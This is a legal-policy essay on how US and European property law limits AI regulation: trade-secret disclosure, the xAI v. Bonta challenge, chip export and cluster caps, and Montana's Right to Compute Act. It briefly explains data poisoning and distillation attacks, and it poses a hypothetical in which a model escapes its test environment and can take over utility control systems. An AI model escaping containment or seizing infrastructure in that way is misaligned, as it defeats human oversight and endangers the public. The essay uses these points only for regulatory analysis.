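A legislature can reduce both the delay and the compensation owed. When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it ended production for private buyers but exempted guns that people already lawfully owned. Smith attributes the exemption partly to a wish to avoid paying for them. Congress could similarly exempt existing AI models and require approval only for new ones. The exemption would have to cover a named version of a model and forbid further training, or a developer could keep improving the exempt model and never need approval.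 It would also leave today's models in use, so Congress would have to deal separately with any that were already too dangerous, and might have to pay for them.

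## Requiring disclosure and inspection when the information is a trade secret

A regulator may want information about a model without restricting its use. The regulator might ask what data Tarn trained on, how the model did in safety tests, or whether an outside expert may examine the weights. Some of these requests would take only staff time to meet, but others would require Tarn to give away the secrets that make up most of its property.

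A regulator can read Tarn's records without destroying the secrets in them if it has the same duty of confidentiality as Tarn's engineers. But if the regulator posts the records online, any rival may use them, and taking them down later doesn't make them secret again. A leak can do as much damage as publication, so Tarn also has reason to care about the regulator's computer security.

### What outsiders can learn from a little information

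Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can be cheap. Suppose a rival sends Tarn's model a million requests to draft contracts and trains a smaller model on the replies. At one cent per answer, the data costs $10,000. The new model has different weights and won't match Tarn's at everything, but it may draft contracts nearly as well and cost far less to build.

Musser describes two other ways to exploit limited information. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tests whether the model responds to a particular text the way it responds to text it was trained on, which suggests that the text was in the training data. In a data poisoning attack, someone plants manipulated text where a developer is likely to collect it. If Tarn announced that it copies a certain forum every March, an attacker would know to post manipulated text there in February.

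These techniques give developers a real reason to resist disclosures that look harmless, but they don't make every disclosure a threat. Tarn already exposes itself to distillation by selling answers to the public, so a court should ask how much a new rule would add to that risk. Disclosing the name of an archive that Tarn quietly licensed could help a rival a good deal, but disclosing that Tarn uses public web pages wouldn't, because rivals would already expect it.

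### When the government has promised secrecy

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data about its effects. Monsanto objected to the agency using its data to assess competitors' products and disclosing some of it to the public. The Court's answer differed across three periods, although the company and the type of data were the same.

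Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide statute did not specify what the agency could do with the data. A criminal law punished officials who revealed trade secrets without authority, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not treat that law as a promise of secrecy to Monsanto. Without an express promise, the company had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and therefore no claim.

From then until September 30, 1978, the statute exempted from disclosure data that a company had designated as a trade secret, as Casebriefs' *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* explains. Because Congress had given Monsanto this exemption to rely on, the agency might have to pay if it disclosed data from those years or used it for a competitor's application.

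After September 1978, an amended statute gave applicants notice of how the agency could use and disclose the data they submitted. The Court held that submitting data in exchange for registration "can hardly be called a taking" if the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

Suppose Tarn gives a regulator its test results in 2027 under a statute that promises confidentiality, and the legislature repeals the promise in 2029. Under *Monsanto*, publishing the 2027 results could be a taking. Publishing results that Tarn submits in 2030 to get a license probably wouldn't be, because Tarn would know when it submitted them that the statute no longer promised confidentiality.

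### When the public benefit is only possible

Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients, other than tobacco and water, by relative amount. The state could publish a list whenever disclosure "could reduce risks to public health." The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked the law by two votes to one in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002). According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

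The three judges gave three different opinions. Judge Selya applied the total-loss rule to the ingredient lists. Judge Torruella would have kept that rule for land, but he found a taking under the Penn Central test, which weighs the circumstances. Holland & Knight (2004) note that Judge Lipez, who dissented, accepted Torruella's test. The companies therefore won by two votes to one, but only Selya applied the total-loss rule. A developer can cite the result as support, but it can't say that the court adopted Selya's rule.

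Torruella objected mainly to how little the state had to show before destroying a valuable secret. Publishing a list might have improved public health, but the law let Massachusetts publish without evidence that it would. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002) summarizes the court as holding that the law was poorly tailored to its purpose and that its speculative gains did not justify the enormous cost to the companies.

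An AI law that let officials publish Tarn's records whenever doing so "could improve safety" would have the same defect. A better law would require the agency to identify a danger to users and explain how publication would help them avoid it.

### Whether a license can require a company to give up secrecy

*Monsanto* suggests a simple way around the Takings Clause. A legislature could require a license to run a frontier model and make every applicant agree that the state may publish what it submits. The argument for this is:

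1. A government may require a license for a dangerous product.
2. A company that knows the terms can decide not to apply.
3. Therefore a company that applies has accepted the loss of secrecy and can't demand compensation for it.

The main objection comes from the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits a government's power to make people surrender a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city would let a store owner expand her shop only if she gave up some of her land, partly for a bicycle path. The Supreme Court held that such a demand must be closely connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportional to it. Otherwise a city could use its permits to get land for free.

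In *Reilly*, Massachusetts argued that companies could avoid disclosure by not selling tobacco in the state. The court answered that the state was offering them no substantial benefit, only the chance to keep selling a legal product. Musser reports that intellectual property scholars disagree about how broadly *Monsanto* applies. Some think a company has no claim if the statute never promised secrecy, while others think forcing a company to give up its secrets for a license is itself unconstitutional.

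The Supreme Court narrowed *Monsanto* in *Horne*, a 2015 case about raisin growers. It explained that Monsanto had received a valuable benefit, permission to sell dangerous chemicals, but that selling raisins is not a special favor for which the government can demand part of the crop. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is more like those chemicals, while one that only writes advertisements is more like the raisins. Tarn's model may do both, so the safest condition would ask only for information about its dangerous abilities. Requiring Tarn to publish its recipe for writing good advertisements to get a biosecurity license would have little to do with the danger.

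### X.AI v. Bonta

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to the state's residents to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law covers both free and paid systems released since January 2022 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

The summary must cover twelve topics. Developers have to name the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and give the number and types of data points. Other topics include copyright, licensing, personal information, cleaning methods, collection dates and synthetic data. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) points out that the law doesn't require developers to disclose weights, model architecture or the full contents of datasets. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defense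 systems, but it has no exemption for trade secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and published a limited summary the next day. The company argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that fuller disclosure would be a per se taking, because the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret. It argued that disclosure would also be a taking under the Penn Central test, because xAI started developing its models in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the disclosure bill, and because competitors would gain more than consumers. As an example, the company said that every developer might train on legal data from court websites, but one that also found a less obvious source could have an advantage until its rivals learned about it.

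xAI also claimed that the law compelled it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague. It didn't know whether a high-level summary meant 100 words or 100 pages.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that he let xAI bring the case because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he thought the complaint described the AI industry rather than xAI's own secrets. xAI conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and it never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on the First Amendment, but that was not enough for an injunction. He also thought the record was too thin to call the law vague.

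It is hard to prove that a secret is valuable without revealing it, but xAI could have asked to describe its datasets under seal. xAI noted in its own motion that courts have issued protective orders for AI training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries, which suggests that a developer can comply in fairly broad terms, though it doesn't prove that xAI has no secrets.

Bernal left the main takings question undecided. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes his remark that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but he didn't have to decide whether publishing such a secret would be a taking, or whether California could have met its aims with a narrower law.

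In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much. If xAI has invented a better way to filter data, it can disclose that it filters data without explaining how. Hattingh thinks California can also defend disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state. That defense is weaker for models released since 2022, because a developer can't go back and decide not to offer them. But the industry was so new when xAI invested that the company could hardly have counted on staying unregulated.

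xAI appealed, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision as of November 28. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the court rules. In the meantime, developers still have to comply.

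The climate decision suggests that an AI disclosure law's First Amendment risk depends on what companies must report. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked rules on supply-chain emissions and companies' climate-related financial risks as likely First Amendment violations. A summary of Tarn's own datasets looks more like the reports the court allowed, while a mandatory public forecast of how AI will affect society might look more like those it blocked.

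### Inspectors in the building

xAI based part of its per se argument on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a case about physical access to farms. A California regulation let union organizers enter a grower's land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a per se taking. The organizers didn't stay permanently, but the state had given outsiders a right to enter private property. A law that let Tarn's rivals or an advocacy group walk through its offices could fail for the same reason.

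The Court made an exception for most government health and safety inspections. A government that grants a permit or license may require access for reasonable inspections if the access is closely connected to the risk and roughly proportional to it. The Court mentioned inspections of pesticide makers, drug companies and nuclear materials. It also made exceptions for occasional trespasses and for lawful searches, such as those under a warrant.

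A resident evaluator is an inspector who works at the developer's premises for months or years. US nuclear regulators already keep resident inspectors at power plants. A resident evaluator at Tarn would be there more often than the union organizers were at the farms, so the government would have to rely on the exception.

Tarn may train and use several new versions of a model between annual visits, which is an argument for a resident evaluator. But a resident could see much more than safety requires, including plans for unrelated products. A statute could limit this by letting the evaluator observe training runs and safety tests but not browse all of Tarn's files. It should also bar the evaluator from working for a competitor for some time afterward, and end the residency if Tarn stops developing models above the danger threshold. An evaluator whom the government appoints and supervises would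 fit the exception better than one from a private group pursuing its own aims.

The exception is easiest to use when inspection is a condition of a license, but the executive order of June 2026 disclaims mandatory licensing. Congress could create a license for dangerous models and make inspection one of its terms. If Congress required inspection without a license, Tarn could more easily argue that it received nothing in return.

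Even an inspection that takes no property can be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. A business can usually ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for access before it has to comply. Inspectors need less permission in closely regulated industries, but in 2015 the Supreme Court listed only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. An AI statute should therefore let Tarn object to a judge before it has to comply, except in emergencies.

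Many evaluations don't require anyone to enter the developer's building. If a government tester queries the model over the internet, *Cedar Point* is barely relevant. The tester may still learn trade secrets, so the rules on confidentiality and publication matter just as much.

### How to draft a disclosure rule

Musser first advises regulators to consider whether disclosure is the right remedy. Learning that a lender's model was trained on biased data doesn't stop the model from treating applicants unfairly. A numerical standard for the model's decisions might, and the developer could meet it without revealing its data. If a regulator still needs information, it can draft a disclosure rule in four steps.

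1. Ask for no more detail than the purpose requires. A rule that reveals less gives the developer less to claim for, and is easier to defend as tailored to its purpose. If buyers need to know whether a model's information is out of date, the developer can give the date its data ends without listing every source.

2. Separate what the regulator may see from what the public may see. Confidential review leaves the trade secret intact. It also lets an agency collect more detail than it could safely publish, such as the exact prompts that got past a safeguard.

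3. State in advance what the agency may publish, and when. Under *Monsanto*, a developer has a weaker claim if it knew the terms before it submitted anything. Musser suggests that a government could simply decline to promise secrecy, which would leave it free to publish later. But a developer that fears publication may record fewer of its problems. A list of what will stay confidential, and for how long, would encourage candor and still give fair notice.

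4. Provide a way to claim compensation. The court in *Reilly* blocked the whole statute because it offered the companies no way to get paid. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration before a company could go to court. With such a route, a judge has less reason to block a law because one disclosure turns out to be a taking.

Suppose an agency wants to publish the exact mix of data behind Tarn's model. Tarn persuades an arbitrator that its rivals would use the mix to take 2 percent of its revenue, which is $12 billion a year, for six months. That is $120 million in lost sales, though the award should be lower because Tarn would avoid the cost of serving those customers. The agency can then decide whether publication is worth paying the award. If a shorter summary would help the public almost as much, it should publish the summary.

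Some laws avoid this calculation by exempting trade secrets. Hattingh expects California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which concern catastrophic risks, to be safer from legal challenge partly for that reason. But an exemption can let a developer hide embarrassing facts by calling them secrets. An agency could reduce this problem by receiving the full document and requiring a reason for each passage the developer removes from the public version.

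Musser advises governments to prepare for lawsuits even if they draft their disclosure rules carefully. A state could argue that in an emergency it may disclose information without paying the owner, or that it has more freedom when it protects public health. Both arguments are more convincing when the information is evidence that a model can help attack hospitals than when it is the size of the model's training set.

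### Three requests to Tarn

A regulator first asks for a training data summary, so that authors and customers can learn roughly what Tarn used. Tarn could publish broad categories of sources, the period of collection, and whether the data includes personal information. If the name of its licensed news archive is a valuable secret, Tarn could give it to the regulator in confidence. It would keep its filtering code secret unless the regulator had a specific reason to check it.

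Biological safety is one such reason. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the California law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against biological and similar misuse, and that nobody can check whether this has been done without transparency. The concern is a good one, but it supports confidential inspection better than publication, because a public list of every paper that Tarn removed would show an attacker which papers to read.

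The regulator next asks for safety test results. The public has a strong interest in knowing what Tarn tested, who ran the tests and which serious weaknesses they found. Tarn could publish those facts and send the full prompts and answers only to the regulator, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers and thousands of complete answers could help a rival distill the model. The rule could require Tarn to publish more detail 90 days after it fixes a flaw. If the flaw put people in immediate danger, the regulator could warn them sooner without explaining how to exploit it.

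The last request is for access to the weights. The regulator should first ask whether it needs them, because testers can learn a lot by querying the model. Direct access is more useful for testing whether a thief could train the safeguards away, or for finding behavior that ordinary queries might miss. Testers could do this work at Tarn's premises, on a machine with no internet connection, and leave with their findings but no copy of the weights. No safety test requires publishing the weights. If the government kept a copy and used it for its own work, Tarn would have a strong claim that the government had appropriated its property.

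A careless evaluator could also lose a copy of the weights. The Takings Clause might not help Tarn in that case, because courts generally distinguish an accident from a decision to take property for public use. The statute should therefore specify who pays if the weights leak during an inspection.

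## Limiting who may own and run large amounts of compute

Chips are much easier to track than a model's weights. Once someone copies the weights, nobody can be sure how many copies exist. A frontier cluster fills large buildings, draws as much electricity as a city and takes months to build, so it is hard to hide. Officials can count the chips and estimate how much training they can do. The chips also come from very few firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A government with influence over those three firms can affect developers worldwide, including ones that would ignore its requests.

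### What a count of chips reveals

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in training. A long training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. The length of a run is then

days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If Tarn's 20,000 chips are H100s, they need about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. With its 80,000 rented chips as well, Tarn needs 29 days. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can therefore tell roughly how soon it could finish a run of a given size.

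The number of chips is a less reliable guide to what the finished model will be able to do. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, 2,500 chips could produce a model that would once have needed 20,000. The regulator could keep lowering its limit, but the limit would then start to cover universities and ordinary businesses.

Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. If one copy of Tarn's model runs on 16 chips, a thief who has the weights needs only 16 chips to use it. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, also do better on hard problems when they use more compute per answer, so their ability doesn't depend on training compute alone. And if Tarn uses most of its chips to answer customers, a limit on its total number of chips could cut off customers without stopping any training. Limits on compute are most useful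 for delaying a developer that has to train a model from scratch, and they do little to stop someone who already has the weights.

### Limits on chip owners in late 2026

| Limit | Right it reduces | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export and resale licenses | Transferring chips | US law; Congress is considering stricter rules |
| Government share of sales revenue | Income from chips | A US condition for certain sales to China |
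| Customer checks by cloud providers | Choosing who may use the chips | US export law, mainly for data centers abroad |
| Location verification | Moving chips without telling anyone | A bill in Congress; Nvidia requires it of some cloud providers |
| Registration | Keeping a cluster's size private | Partly law: California will require data centers to report their size |
| Cap on cluster size | Using chips together | Proposal |
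| Pause on new data centers or grid connections | Use of land, buildings and new chips | Law in some states and localities |

### Selling chips

The United States requires a license to export advanced chips to China, but the government can change its mind about granting one. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

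Some members of Congress want to take part of this decision away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licenses for countries such as China, and the updated version that Lau and colleagues describe would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips there. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

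The usual way around an export ban is to buy through a company in another country. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this route by requiring licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so it can restrict domestic resale. Qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements.

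The best objection to export bans is that they give Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, a protected home market in which to improve its chips. According to The Business Times, this argument still holds after the testimony of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It implies that a ban probably loses value over time, but not that a ban is useless, since China might need years to catch up.

The administration allowed the H200 sales in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. This limits Nvidia's right to income but leaves it free to sell. The government would have to define revenue carefully. Nvidia would owe $7,500 on a chip sold for $30,000, but it might owe only $5,000 if it charged $20,000 for the chip and $10,000 for the software to run it.

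A revenue share is also a poor safety measure, because the buyer can do the same things with the chip whether or not the government was paid. It also gives officials a financial reason to approve sales. It may also be illegal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export statute forbids fees for license applications. The government might avoid both prohibitions by collecting the money as a tariff when chips from Taiwan pass through the United States, but a court could still treat that tariff as an export tax.

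### Renting chips to foreign customers

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centers there served customers in China over the internet, so the chips never had to enter China.

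The November rule requires a license when a supplier knows its chips are going to a data center that provides a large amount of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much computing a chip can do. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this is about 750 H100s. By the formula above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could still run a finished model for many customers.

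The rule limits a data center owner's right to choose its customers, even after the owner has bought the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator in Malaysia that bought its chips to serve local banks needs permission if it later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Suppliers have to check what the data center knows about its customers' owners. If the data center won't share this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

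Renting 700 chips at each of several sites probably wouldn't evade the rule for a single training run, because the rule counts linked data centers together, including sites that share workloads. It might work for running separate copies of a model, which don't need to communicate. A developer could also hire a company in Singapore that has no Chinese owner. Katten points out that the rule covers customers who train or provide models for companies in restricted countries, but a data center can't easily tell whom its customer is working for.

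The rule may also go beyond the statute, since the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that cloud computing was outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new power. BIS can reply that the rule restricts what happens to American chips, which BIS clearly has the authority to control, and that a buyer's intended use has always mattered in licensing decisions. That reply is more convincing for new shipments than for chips an operator already owns.

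According to National Law Review, BIS also says that a 2023 rule against exporting chips "for an entity" in China has always covered these rentals. An operator that relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument that it did not have fair warning, at least against a penalty for past rentals.

### Locating, registering and capping clusters

The Chip Security Act, another of the bills attached to the defense package, would require location tracking for advanced chips. A server at a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away.

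A smuggler could disconnect the chip or copy its secret key to another device near the server, so a chip that stops responding should trigger an inspection. Location checks also cannot detect remote use, such as someone in Shanghai using a chip in Singapore. Owners may reasonably worry that hackers could use the mechanism to break into the chips, or that a government could later use it to switch them off. A statute could address the second worry by allowing only location checks.

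With a registration law, a government would know who has large clusters. California came close to one in September 2026. National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026) reports that qualifying data centers will have to report their size, electrical capacity and energy use to the state's energy commission. The law is about energy and water, so these reports won't show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers. A safety regulator would also need the number and type of chips, and which other sites they are linked to. If Tarn considers its capacity a trade secret, it could report confidentially. An owner could try to avoid registering by dividing its chips among several companies, so the law should require each company to name its parent.

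A cap on cluster size limits an owner's right to use its chips together but lets the owner keep them all. If a cap of 50,000 chips forced Tarn to halve its cluster of 100,000, Tarn could still complete a run of 10^26 operations, but it would take 58 days instead of 29. A cap on the total operations in one run would target the danger more directly, but the regulator would need records of what the chips did. Either kind of cap would have to count linked sites together, or Tarn could evade it by splitting its chips between two connected buildings.

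### Pausing power and construction

The fastest-spreading limits concern electricity, water and noise. Texas paused data-center connections in August 2026. *Data Center Backlash Fogs Finance Picture For New Projects* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that New York had already passed a moratorium on large data centers. On November 3, restrictions were on the ballot in 40 jurisdictions across 10 states, and voters approved nearly all of them, according to preliminary results in MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. State legislators have also become less eager to attract data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 11 percent of recent data-center bills offered or increased incentives, down from 32 percent in an earlier count.

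A pause on grid connections leaves the owner with its land and chips but stops it from running the chips there on grid power. The owner can still move the chips to another state or, if the pause doesn't also cover construction, generate its own power. If Tarn had spent $500 million on a building before the pause, it would lose much more than a rival that had only chosen a site, so a fair pause might exempt projects already under construction.

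These measures do little for AI safety. A pause on new connections stops a hospital's data center along with a developer's, and a dangerous model can keep training in a cluster that already has power. A pause may also weaken competition. If nobody else can connect a large cluster for a year, Tarn's cloud company can charge more for the 80,000 chips it is already running. The pauses are easier to defend as a way to protect the grid or keep household bills down while a state decides who should pay for new power lines.

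### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it.

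Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers. By the formula above, they would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so someone with an unmonitored cluster just below the threshold could make little progress alone. The low threshold also leaves some margin in case training methods improve. But it would cover many universities and small companies that have no plans to build a frontier model, and inspectors would still have to find chips that owners hid before the agreement took effect.

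Under the treaty, Tarn could still own its 20,000 chips and use them to serve existing models, but it would lose the right to decide where to keep them and what to train on them. Its next frontier model would be illegal, since the treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations is one percent of the SB 1047 threshold. A treaty can't override the Takings Clause, so an American owner could still claim compensation in a US court, most plausibly if officials took custody of the chips. A government that joined the treaty might do better to offer to buy chips at a fair price, because owners who expected to get nothing would have more reason to hide them.

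MIRI's draft is a reasonable response if MIRI is right about the danger, because a limit in one country would only move the training elsewhere. The draft is very hard to justify if the danger is much smaller or if better safeguards could control it.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Other people think governments already restrict computing too readily. Barkley and Chinault worry in *Right to Compute Explained* that rules for the largest developers will set a precedent for ordinary people, so that a family might need special approval to run a powerful home server. They want states to punish harmful conduct without restricting computing capacity. That approach works for fraud, because the police can act after the first few victims, but it works less well if the first harm could be a catastrophe.

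Montana enacted the first state law of this kind in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." This standard closely resembles strict scrutiny, the test US courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. It is much harder for a government to meet than the Penn Central test. Unlike Penn Central, it determines whether the restriction may stand at all, even if the state pays the owner.

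The Act defines its terms broadly. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and services, so the Act probably covers Tarn's weights as well as its chips. Government actions include permits, tests and conditions that restrict the normal use of those resources. A duty to report a cluster's size might not count as a government action, because the owner could still use the cluster as before.

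A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" in protecting the public that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
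- preventing or ending nuisances that data centers create.

The list isn't exhaustive. It doesn't mention models that could help someone attack a hospital, but a court would surely accept preventing such attacks as an interest of the highest order. Under the last example, a county can still act against a data center whose noise keeps neighbors awake, though it might have to order quieter fans before ordering a shutdown.

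The Act describes the restrictions it covers as ones "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression." It is unclear whether this means that every restriction on lawful computing infringes those rights, or that an owner must first prove that a particular restriction does. The legislature's findings support the first reading, because they apply the same test to "any restrictions." A company in Tarn's position would also have to persuade the court that it counts as a citizen for this purpose.

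The Act places one duty on AI users. An organization that lets a "critical" AI system control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan it prepared under federal requirements is enough. The duty is fairly light, because the organization can write the policy after it deploys the system and the Act specifies no penalty. A system is critical if it makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the Act doesn't define.

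The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says Montana also requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review, but neither is in the enacted text. A legislator who wants to copy Montana's safeguards should work from the statute, and may well want to add the shutdown mechanism.

The Act protects owners better against agencies and counties than against the legislature. Its definition of government includes every branch of state government, but an ordinary statute can't stop a later legislature from passing a conflicting one. If Montana's legislature passed a cap on clusters, a court would probably treat the cap as an exception to the Act. Tarn would then have to argue that the cap violated the state constitution, which, according to the Act, already protects a right to compute. The court could consider that interpretation but wouldn't have to accept it.

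### Other states

Montana appears to have been the only state with such a law by December 2026. New Hampshire came closest to passing one. Its House passed a bill with nearly the same test in March, but the Senate sent it for further study and it did not become law (Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026)). The House had already rejected a proposed constitutional amendment on January 7, after a committee voted 17–0 against it (New Hampshire General Court's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025)).

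Legislators in Ohio and South Carolina introduced similar bills, but there is no sign that either state enacted one. A measure in Idaho failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. More bills are likely, because the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has published a model Right to Compute Act. These bills will have to compete with the growing number of bills that restrict data centers.

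### Testing a cap on cluster size

Suppose a Montana agency uses its general power to regulate industrial hazards to ban anyone from linking more than 50,000 advanced chips. Tarn's cloud company has 80,000 linked H100s in the state and sues under the Right to Compute Act.

In the first version of the case, the agency has weak evidence. It cites an open letter and a survey in which experts put the chance of an AI disaster between 0.01 percent and 20 percent, and it hasn't tested any model. The agency can't win by arguing that the cap makes the cluster unlawful, since any restriction would then satisfy the Act. The court would accept that preventing a disaster is a compelling interest, but the agency has to show that the cap is "demonstrably necessary", and a survey with such a wide range doesn't show that.

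The cap is also badly tailored. It stops the cloud company from using 80,000 linked chips to forecast the weather but lets Tarn train a dangerous model on 50,000. The agency could have started by requiring tests or confidential reports, which would restrict the owner less and produce better evidence. The agency would almost certainly lose a legal challenge to the cap.

Now suppose three independent laboratories find that every model trained with more than 10^27 operations can take over the control systems of electric utilities. Suppose also that no safeguard reliably prevents this, and that one model broke out of its test environment before its training had finished. The danger would then be well established, and testing a model just before release would be too late, because it could escape during training.

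Even so, the agency could lose if it kept this rule. At the rate used above, 80,000 H100s need about 362 days to perform 10^27 operations and 50,000 need about 579, so the cap would delay the dangerous model by seven months while still forbidding the weather forecasts. The agency should instead forbid training runs above 10^27 operations, let owners run existing models on as many chips as they like, and end the ban after a year unless new evidence justifies extending it. It could also exempt a developer that proved it could contain the model. That rule would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge.

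The cloud company's best remaining argument would be that Tarn could do the same training in Wyoming. A utility in Montana would then be in as much danger as before, and a court might doubt that a ban that doesn't make anyone safer is necessary. The agency could answer that each run it prevents reduces the total risk, but it would need evidence that developers wouldn't move, and an agreement with neighboring states would help.

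A national ban would largely avoid this problem, and the Montana Act couldn't stop one. The Act defines government as state and local government and expressly leaves federal law alone, and a valid federal law would override a conflicting state law anyway. Tarn's cloud company can't use the Act against the November export rule, and couldn't use it against a cap that Congress passed.

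## Testing a restriction under European property law

Tarn also sells its model in Europe, where it earns a quarter of its $12 billion a year. European law also protects property, but European courts spend less effort than American ones deciding whether a limit counts as a taking. They mainly ask whether the limit is proportionate, and they can annul it if it isn't. Compensation can make a heavy limit proportionate.

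### The two guarantees

The first guarantee is Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states that include Britain and every EU member. It expressly gives companies as well as people a general right to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. A state may deprive them of those possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law. It may also control how owners use their property if the control serves the general interest. An owner who loses in the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

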